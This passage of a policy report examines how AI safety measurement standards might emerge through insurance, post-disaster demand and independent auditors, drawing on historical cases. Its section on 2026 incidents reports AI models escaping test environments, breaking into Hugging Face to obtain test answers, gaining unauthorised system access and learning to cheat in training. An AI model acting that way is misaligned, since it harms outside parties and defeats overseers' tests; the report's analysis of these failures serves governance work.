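Trout doubts that insurers in an ordinary competitive market would correct these problems. An insurer that pays to make its clients safer may lose them to a competitor, which can offer a lower premium because the clients are now safer. Studies have found that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. The same problem could discourage competing insurers from developing a measurement standard, because the insurer that pays for the tests can't keep all the benefits.

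Trout therefore proposes a law that would make a few leading developers buy about $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or a biological weapon. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurer that they own, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating. Trout expects this to produce a single specialised insurer. Ideally it would be a mutual, which belongs to its policyholders. Nuclear power operators in the United States insure some of their risks this way.

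If the law instead applied to many companies and covered everyday harms up to about $100 million, Trout expects insurers to compete for market share and wait to see what losses occur. Trout also expects the largest firms to insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), and insurers to exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members and would have good reason to develop tests for the risks it covered. But its members would be the same AI companies that already want to write their own standards. They would have a stronger reason to check each other, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. The public would have no more say than it has now.

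Liability law would affect the standard too. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A monopoly insurer could then save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because its clients would meet them easily and lose fewer cases. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage it causes even if it was careful. The insurer could then save money only by reducing the damage.

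### Sparse data and uninsurable losses

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company. Trout largely accepts this but replies that insurers can require specific safeguards, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication, and can set premiums by a company's size and industry.

Insurance may reduce harm without producing a measure of trustworthiness. A safeguard that insurers require can become common practice without anyone measuring how well it works. And if two developers of the same size in the same industry pay the same premium, the safer one can't lower its premium by proving that it is safer.

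Cyber insurers' results fit this pattern. An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its premiums that it pays out in claims, and insurers usually aim for 40–60%. In 2017, two cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, but the loss ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and has since fallen. So cyber insurers have generally charged enough to cover claims across their policies as a whole. As Trout acknowledges, this doesn't show that they can tell which clients are safest, and extensive exclusions also protected their profits.

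Insurers also need to know who is legally responsible when AI causes harm. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price AI risk until governments settle this. Hadfield and Freedman want governments to set the outcomes AI systems must achieve and to license competing private organisations to verify them. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it submits to such verification, and insurers could then charge that developer less. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model.

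Fathom's *The Missing Layer* finds that insurers lack loss records, shared standards and credible outside evaluations for AI. This makes relying on insurers to create a standard somewhat circular, because they need one to price the risk. UL's history suggests a solution, since fire insurers paid for tests together and wrote the standards later.

Catastrophes are harder to insure. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to cover frontier developers for up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit. Cover of $300 million would cost $18–30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical cyber insurance rates. Trout expects hardly any insurer to offer cover much above $500 million. If no mutual formed, the government could force insurers to share the risk, but then regulation would be creating the market.

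Insurers also do badly with disasters they haven't imagined. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while property and cyber insurers had overlooked their exposure and lost heavily. Tests have the same weakness, because people can only design them to look for failures they have thought of. If an AI disaster were large enough to bankrupt the insurer, even a perfectly designed policy would leave most victims unpaid.

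Effective private regulation could also make it seem less urgent for governments to build their own expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously but points out that insurers have sometimes helped governments regulate. American car insurers, for example, promoted airbags and then lobbied for a law requiring them.

### Who would be in charge

Private companies would write most of the measures. AIUC writes AIUC-1, and Munich Re and Armilla can agree on a measure with the client for each contract. A bond's issuer and its advisers would draft the trigger, and investors could only accept it, bargain over it or refuse to buy. Sulphur dioxide trading is the exception, because Congress and the EPA decided how to measure emissions before anyone could trade.

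Insurance is easier to keep up to date than a bond. Policies usually last a year, so an insurer can ask for a new test at each renewal. A three-year bond normally keeps the same trigger until it matures, by which time the test behind it could be badly out of date.

Who assesses the system varies. AIUC authorises auditors and the vendor picks one, but AIUC does the technical testing itself. Munich Re and Armilla do their own assessments. A bond contract would normally name the party that decides whether the trigger has been met.

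Insurers set the consequences by raising premiums, adding conditions or refusing cover. But American state regulators can reject the wording of many policies, and legislatures and courts decide when a company is liable. A company can also go without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

A client can dispute a refused claim in court, and someone harmed by an AI system can usually sue the company that used it. If that company has cover, the insurer may pay. But neither lawsuit directly challenges the standard. The victim of a data leak could win compensation while the insurer kept using the test that missed it, as long as paying for such leaks cost less than a better test.

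## Standards demanded after major failures

A weak test can stay in use for years if the failures it misses cause only small losses. A widely publicized disaster is harder to ignore, so some people expect AI to get a proper measurement standard only after one occurs. They argue that the public, buyers and politicians would then demand proof that AI systems are safe, and that this demand would produce the standard.

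The first half of the argument is often right. The day after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked another company, Fortune (2026) was asking whether this "warning shot" would finally lead to AI safety regulation. The second half depends on four premises:

- People notice the failure.
- They attribute it to something measurable.
- A method for measuring it is ready, or nearly ready.
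- Some body has the authority to impose the method.

If one of these is false, the demand may lead to a ban, a lawsuit or an inquiry instead. Suppose their chances are 90%, 70%, 30% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. A serious failure then has about a 9% chance of producing an enforceable standard. If researchers had prepared a method in advance, raising the third figure to 90%, the chance would be about 28%. A bigger disaster mostly raises the first figure, which is already high, so preparation could matter more than the size of the disaster.

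### Boiler explosions and the ASME code

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. Federal inspectors already checked steamboat boilers. Boilers kept exploding, but American factories had no national boiler code for another half century.

A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in March 1905, and another wrecked a shoe factory in Lynn the next year. In 1907 Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, and Ohio adopted its own rules in 1911. A manufacturer could build a boiler that was legal in one state and illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform code, and the first edition is dated 1914. The deaths led to the state rules, but manufacturers who didn't want to follow different rules in every state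 probably did as much to bring about the national code.

Investigators blamed the Brockton explosion on a hidden crack in a riveted seam. Engineers already knew how to calculate the pressure a boiler could safely hold, and the ASME code used this formula:

$$P=\frac{S\,t\,E}{R\,F}$$

$S$ is the steel's strength, $t$ is the plate's thickness, $E$ is the seam's strength as a fraction of the solid plate's, $R$ is the boiler's radius and $F$ is a safety factor of 5. With steel of 55,000 pounds per square inch, half-inch plates, a seam 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the limit is about 147 pounds per square inch. An inspector could then fill the boiler with water at one and a half times that pressure and check whether the boiler held.

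All four premises were true of boilers. The explosions were public, the cause was physical, the method existed, and a state could forbid the use of a boiler that failed. A national code still took nearly ten years after the Brockton explosion, and each state then had to decide whether to adopt it.

### Two fires and the hose couplings

The Great Baltimore Fire began on 7 February 1904. Engine companies arrived by train from Washington within a few hours, but their hoses wouldn't fit Baltimore's hydrants. According to *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004), the fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Manufacturers had patented their own connections, partly to keep out competitors, and the country had about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling.

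Within about a year, in 1905, a committee of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) standardized the diameter and number of threads per inch for two connections, a small one for hoses and a larger one for fire engines. NIST's *History* reports that the committee used data from a national survey of threads by the agency's staff.

Cities were much slower to adopt it. By 1914, only 287 of some 8,000 cities and towns had conforming equipment. Some 897 cities had agreed to adopt the standard by 1917, but only 390 were using it. A century after the fire, Seck and Evans found that just 18 of the 48 largest American cities had hydrants that fully met it, though about 40 had at least the standard hose connection.

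This is surprising, because a standard coupling, like a standard plug, should spread easily. But a city benefited from converting only when it needed its neighbours' help with a very large fire, while it had to pay for new hydrants straight away. Fire engines could carry adaptors instead. No national body could make a city convert, so the fourth premise was false, and some cities changed only after a major fire of their own. In 1991, mismatched connections hampered firefighters in Oakland, California, during a fire that killed 25 people, and the city then replaced all its hydrants.

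Boston had this problem before Baltimore did. The Great Boston Fire of 1872 killed 14 people, and outside crews couldn't connect to the local hydrants, according to *A Guide to FDC Thread Standards in Different Jurisdictions* by QRFS, which sells fire equipment. Water shortages and narrow streets also hindered the crews. *National Standard Hose Couplings* reproduces a passage in which a convention later reported in favour of a uniform coupling for every fire department in the country. But there was no national standard until 33 years after the Boston fire.

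The two fires exposed the same fault, and both destroyed much of a city centre. An important difference is that by 1904 there were organisations that could write a standard. Fire insurers and the NFPA, founded in 1896, had already been arguing for one with little support, and the government had opened a national measurement laboratory in 1901. Comparing two fires can't prove that having these organisations was decisive, but the comparison fits the third premise well.

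### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments reduced the emergency cooling. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage, so few people noticed, and the lesson didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

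In October 1979, a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident reported that the main problems were with people and organisations more than equipment. It called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, less than nine months after the accident. INPO sends experts to each plant, usually about every two years, and grades how well the company runs it. It shares the grades with the heads of all the companies but not with the public.

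INPO's founders could move quickly because there were few of them and an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against them all. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the following decade, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone.

INPO's authority depends heavily on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty, and the owner then replaced its senior managers.

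### A wrongful arrest

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's camera. The case drew attention, and much of the cause was measurable. NIST already had a method, having tested such software for years. A month before the arrest, it had published results showing that many programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones.

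Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. The settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone based solely on a face-recognition match. This may well protect people better than a small improvement in the software would, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. A court can decide whether the police wronged one man without setting a limit for every vendor, and no other body used the case to impose one nationally.

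| Failure | What people blamed | Method at the time | Who could impose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston fire, 1872 | Mismatched couplings, among other things | No agreed design | No national body | No national standard for 33 years |
| Baltimore fire, 1904 | Mismatched couplings | Proposals and a survey | Each city, for itself | Standard in 1905, slow adoption |
| Brockton explosion, 1905 | A cracked seam | Calculations and pressure tests | States | State rules from 1907, then the ASME code |
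| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Training and management | Expert inspection | The industry, with a regulator behind it | INPO and its confidential grades |
| Detroit arrest, 2020 | A false match and how police used it | NIST's tests | No body set a national pass mark | Lawsuit and settlement |

### Why famous successes exaggerate the effect

Histories of standards like to begin with a disaster. Suppose that 100 serious failures occur and ten lead to a standard. Historians of standards write about nine of those ten, because the disaster explains where the standard came from, but they write about only nine of the other 90. Their readers see 18 failures, half of which led to a standard, although the true share is a tenth. With $r$ as the true share, $s$ as the chance that someone tells the story of a success and $f$ as the same chance for a failure that led nowhere, the share that readers see is

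$$\frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)f}$$

Coincidence adds to the error, because most standards in a dangerous industry will closely follow a disaster even if disasters have no influence on them. For example, if notable disasters happen at random, once every two years on average, there is a 78% chance that at least one falls in the three years before any given date. Boilers exploded so often that ASME's code would almost certainly have come soon after an explosion whenever it was published.

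Standards also form without a disaster. ISO 9000 spread because large customers asked for it, and Underwriters Laboratories grew out of routine inspections for insurers. To measure the effect of failures, a researcher would have to select them by how much harm they did, without knowing what followed, and then count how many led to standards. The five cases above are too few for that, and they were chosen partly because they are well known. They are better evidence about which premises matter than about how often a failure leads to a standard.

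### Plans that exist before the crisis

Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argues that crises rarely create new ways of governing and more often activate existing ones. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. The amendment had been drafted years before governments had the political will to agree on it. Chatham House therefore advises governments to draft AI agreements now, define in advance what would trigger them, and give the national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis.

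The Baltimore standard fits this view because its supporters were already campaigning for a standard. INPO fits less well because it was a new organisation, though it relied on an existing regulator and on companies that already worked together.

Chatham House's argument is about governance in general, but it also applies to measurement. People under pressure have little time to compare tests, so they will probably pick one that already exists, whether or not it is good. Someone who has already finished a draft may therefore have more power than anyone who becomes interested after the disaster.

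Chatham House also warns that people often disagree about what caused a crisis, as they did about the origins of COVID-19. This matters because the cause determines what a standard should measure.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and disclosed the incident before OpenAI did.

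The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident from its own tests, in which agents with permission to use the internet had acted against real people and organisations.

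Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October. It describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

The first premise clearly holds for these incidents. Demonstrators had already marched in San Francisco in July against the AI race, and in September the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* cited the summer's hacking when it called for enforceable standards. But the public learned about several of the incidents only because the organisations responsible chose to publish them. A developer that expects disclosure to bring expensive rules has a reason to disclose less about later incidents.

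### Competing explanations

The second premise is less secure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives several causes for the July incidents, and each suggests a different measure:

- The test environment was badly secured. An inspector could measure how well it holds an agent that tries to get out.
- The model was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. An evaluator could count how often it exceeds its instructions.
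- Flaws in training may have taught the model to cheat. An auditor could measure the share of training tasks that reward cheating.

Anthropic has some evidence for the last two. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks from real training runs, and in simulations that model tried to break out and attack other systems. Models without this training misbehaved less. In a separate analysis, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

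These experiments make it unlikely that poor security was the whole explanation. They don't show how much each cause contributed, and Anthropic says cheating in training was not the only cause. It also believes the behaviour is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That is plausible, but Anthropic has a strong interest in its being true. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, took on a joint assessment of how OpenAI's models behaved, which should help establish the causes.

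A standard would have to distinguish between these measures. No agent can escape a perfectly sealed test environment, however hard it tries. A developer could therefore report zero escapes for either a reckless model or a cautious one, and a buyer who planned to connect the model to the internet could not tell from that result which it was.

### A new test, but no new standard

The third premise is partly true. In March 2026, four months before OpenAI's disclosure, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a closed test environment. At the end of September, it published results from a new evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's own incident had involved this kind of attack.

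This evaluation comes closest to a new measure that followed from the failures, although AISI may have begun it earlier. It doesn't set a pass mark, and no known law or contract requires one. Its validity is also in question, because a simulated test can't easily show what a model would do once it knew the world was real. Anthropic suspects that the models in its July incidents kept believing they were in a simulation even as contrary evidence built up.

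Other documents from the same months are poor evidence for the crisis argument. UK AISI announced the completion of the international network's guidance on testing on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so little of it can have been a response. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale, but it deals with a different problem, jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to the ratings for software flaws.

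Developers and testers also changed their own practices. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, as Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported in August. Anthropic paused some of its evaluations, added a monitor that can stop an agent in real time, and asked outside evaluators who test its models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They should:

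- isolate the test environment and check it before each evaluation;
- confirm that the task is solvable, because agents tend to look for other routes when it isn't;
- state in every prompt what the agent may and may not do;
- monitor each run and stop it if the agent exceeds those limits.

AISI paused its highest-risk tests too. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations before resuming most of its work. These are sensible rules for running tests safely, but they don't measure the model.

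### What officials did

Officials have so far relied on powers they already had, as Chatham House would predict. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency polices unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can investigate whether a company's safety claims were true even without a standard for how safe a model should be. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October disclosure also prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

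In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

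The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which would be $1.5 billion for a developer with sales of $50 billion. But the AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests, so the Act may not cover models that escape a test environment, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. An investigation could still settle what counts as adequate risk assessment, which might later become the basis of a standard.

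Britain has expertise but lacks the powers to match. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November, finds no agreed thresholds for acceptable risk, no compulsory incident reporting and no legal power to access models. AISI, which is not a regulator, has begun work on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives rapid progress in AI as the reason for this work and says that AISI isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

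By early December, the incidents had led to investigations, voluntary changes and probably one new test, but no agreed measurement standard. They may still produce one. Only about five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, while the Baltimore standard took about a year and the boiler code much longer.

### Standards that measure the last failure

A standard written in a hurry may prevent only a repeat of the failure that prompted it. Anthropic's August practices illustrate this risk because they apply to cyber evaluations, where the July incidents took place. An evaluator could follow all of them and still have no rule for an agent that submits a form on a government website during some other task. The October cases show how narrow the practices were, but not that they failed, since they weren't written for those cases. Anthropic plans to extend the practices beyond evaluations.

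The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the lack of a "common measuring stick" for AI and would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Such testing is a good minimum requirement, because a scale that rated the summer's hacking as harmless would be useless. But the best-documented incidents come from tests of hacking skills, and a scale that fits them could still misjudge the hazards of an AI agent in a hospital.

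Failures also draw attention to harms that are easy to see. Suppose one hacked company loses $50 million, while a biased hiring tool costs 50,000 applicants $2,000 each. The second harm is twice as large, but each applicant sees only a rejection. Demand after a failure is therefore more likely to produce a way to measure security than a way to measure fairness.

Waiting for a better standard also allows incidents that a hasty one would have prevented. Suppose ten incidents a year would happen without a standard. A hasty standard prevents 40% of them, while a careful one prevents 70% but takes two years longer to write. Over five years, the hasty standard prevents 20 incidents and the careful one prevents 21. If the careful standard replaces the hasty one after two years, the two together prevent 29. A hasty standard does the most damage when it becomes hard to change, perhaps because laws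 cite it or firms have spent money to comply with it. A fixed expiry date would force a review.

Standards for some technologies need more revision than others. The specifications for hydrant connections were the same in 2004 as in 1905. That stability is useful for couplings, but a test of AI agents that stayed the same for so long would be seriously flawed.

### Who gains control after a failure

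Whoever already has a draft, or the staff to produce one quickly, will probably write the standard. Engineers wrote the standards for boilers, a fire-safety association wrote those for couplings, and the industry itself wrote those for nuclear plants. For AI, the most likely candidates are the large developers, perhaps through their planned standards authority, and public institutes such as AISI.

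The organisation that wrote a standard normally revises it too. After a few years without another major failure, outsiders may lose interest while the firms that have to comply keep sending experts, so an industry could weaken a standard it had no chance of stopping originally.

States controlled who could inspect boilers, while INPO organises its own inspections. AI developers currently choose most of their outside evaluators. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks developers to use evaluators they do not own and whose pay does not depend on what they find.

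The consequences of a bad result depend on the fourth premise. A state could ban a dangerous boiler, but nobody outside a city could make the city replace its hydrants. For AI, the European Commission has the clearest power to fine the developers of leading models, if the Act covers the failure. The British committee wants the government to decide how much risk is acceptable, but the government would first need the legal powers to enforce its decisions.

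This route handles complaints worst. Hugging Face could investigate the intrusion and publish its own account because it is a technology company with a security team. A person whose details an agent misused might never find out, and if they did, they could not easily tell whether to complain to the developer, the evaluator or a regulator. The committee lists poor liability and redress among the gaps in British law. INPO was set up to answer to the companies that run the plants, and because its grades are confidential, people who live near a plant have little to challenge.

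## Who appoints, pays and checks the assessors

Checking whether an AI system meets a standard takes much longer than checking whether a hose fits a hydrant, and the answer can depend on who does the testing. Much of the control over a standard can therefore pass from the parliament, consortium or group of insurers that agreed on it to the assessors who apply it.

Suppose a standard allows the electricity company's chatbot to disclose personal data in at most one conversation in 1,000. An assessor runs 10,000 conversations and finds eight clear disclosures and six doubtful ones, such as confirming a customer's street but not the house number. The chatbot passes with a rate of 0.08% if the assessor ignores the doubtful cases, but fails with 0.14% if the assessor counts them. A better-written standard would leave fewer doubtful cases, but there will always be some.

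A company that chooses and pays its assessor can hire one who usually gives clients the benefit of the doubt. Lenient assessors will keep more clients than strict ones, even if all of them are sincere.

Money can also tempt an assessor to pass a system that clearly failed. Suppose a client will bring in $500,000 over the next five years if it passes and nothing if it fails. There is a 5% chance that someone exposes a false pass, which would cost the assessor $4 million in lost business. A false pass then costs $200,000 on average, while an honest fail costs $500,000. In general, honesty pays when

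$$dH>F$$

where $d$ is the chance of exposure, $H$ is what exposure costs the assessor, and $F$ is the future fees it loses by failing the client. Here $d$ would have to exceed 12.5%. A government can make honesty pay by repeating some of the tests (which raises $d$), by fining careless assessors (which raises $H$), or by taking the choice of assessor away from the client (which reduces $F$).

### An experiment in Gujarat

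The best evidence on assessors' incentives comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

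Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers studied 473 of these factories for two years, starting in 2009. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
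- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, as they might be if auditors had made them up.

Across the pollutants studied, auditors under the old system falsely reported roughly 30% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at factories under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it accurately under the old system.

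Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The effect was moderate, but the experiment changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits. The reduction probably depended on the regulator, which could punish factories and now received reports it could believe.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat checks might have left auditors with no reason to lie but also no reason to work hard. The regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015.

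Repeat checks could work well for AI because a developer can save the exact version of a system that the assessor tested, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The checks can also be small. If an assessor reports a failure rate of 1% and the true rate is 5%, repeating 200 tests would find about ten failures instead of the two the report implies. But repeating a test can't reveal a fault in the test itself. If a system recognises tests and behaves better in them, the assessor and the checker will get the same wrong answer.

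### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began to charge the companies and banks that issue the debt. American rules for banks, insurers and other investors came to depend on ratings, so issuers needed them even if investors doubted their quality.

The agencies switched to charging issuers at different times, which let researchers test the effect of who pays. From 1971 to June 1974, Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) that S&P's ratings in that period were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P began to charge issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing suggests that payment influenced the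 ratings, though the comparison doesn't show which agency's ratings were more accurate.

By the 2000s, the agencies were earning a lot from rating securities backed by home loans. A fairly small number of banks created these securities, and each could take a lot of repeat business to another agency. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. Conflicts of interest were one cause of the bad ratings. Another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could also have made.

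Issuers could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the rating they liked best. This is called rating shopping, and it inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three laboratories test an AI system whose true score is 70, and their results vary around 70 with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the developer publishes only the best result, the published score averages

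$$70+0.85\,\sigma$$

which is about 74 if $\sigma$ is 5 and 78.5 if it is 10. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), made this argument about securities. As securities became more complicated, honest opinions about them differed more, so shopping paid better. It would probably pay well for AI systems too, because a change of prompts, software or grader can move a score a long way. A developer couldn't shop in secret if it had to register every assessment before it began and publish every result.

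Lawsuits did little to discipline the agencies at the time. The agencies argued that their ratings were opinions, which American law protects as free speech. S&P eventually agreed, in 2015, to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states.

In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the Commission never set up the board. Issuers still choose and pay most of their raters.

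### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and make AI companies buy their services. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would probably have to buy such services. They first published the idea in 2019.

The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars or comparable accuracy across groups for facial recognition. Each private regulator would develop its own way of achieving the outcome and could write rules, monitor its clients and impose penalties. A regulator of banks, for example, might use software to sample a bank's transactions automatically. Companies could choose their regulator and switch later.

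Hadfield and Clark want this arrangement to solve two problems. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that if industry standards bodies write them instead, those bodies make decisions about values that voters can't influence. Under their plan, elected governments set the goals and private regulators work out how to meet them.

They expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on protecting the public, because a regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes the government sets can lose its licence. The government would measure results, for example by counting accidents involving each regulator's clients, auditing random samples of transactions, or trying to break into systems that a regulator had approved. It might also have to limit each regulator's market share, so that companies could still hire another regulator if one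 lost its licence.

Their most detailed example concerns the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Companies would have to hire a licensed firm to attack their models and look for weaknesses. Nobody knows the right metric yet, so an expert group would license these firms on the general principle that their work should justify "high confidence" in a model's safety. The group would add specific requirements later, so in the early years it would largely decide what the standard meant.

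### Independent verification organisations

California has passed a much weaker version of this idea. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, will let a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored the bill.

*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version of the bill, in which a state commission would have published two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and a stricter one for going beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards, according to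 BSA, a software industry group that still considers a state scheme premature.

Those amendments changed who writes the standard. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency decides whether the applicant qualifies, after considering existing standards and consulting working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Because the assessors will largely choose their own measures, two IVOs could test the same chatbot in different ways and reach different conclusions.

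The law lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a company that fails can still hire another assessor the next year, so the IVO still has $F$ to lose.

Companies don't have to use an IVO. One reason to do so is that a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system must treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive. A good report would give a developer some legal protection, but the developer could still be held liable. The Ohio bill's presumption of reasonable care would protect developers more, which would make a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

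The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria, and the law appropriated no money for the work. Fathom (2026) reports that Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up the work. He signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

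California will vet auditors but doesn't require audits. Illinois does require them, under a law that its governor signed in July 2026. The largest frontier developers must have an independent audit every year. The bill that the legislature passed covered developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and let auditors see any material they reasonably needed. But the developer picks and hires the auditor, who mainly checks whether the developer followed the law and its own published safety framework.

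A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would combine the two. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to retain one twice a year, though they would still choose which one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill for a national system of third-party verification, followed in July with Fathom's support.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (September 2026) is the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI developers, and decide which auditor assesses which developer. Because developers wouldn't choose their auditors, an auditor could fail a model without losing the developer's business.

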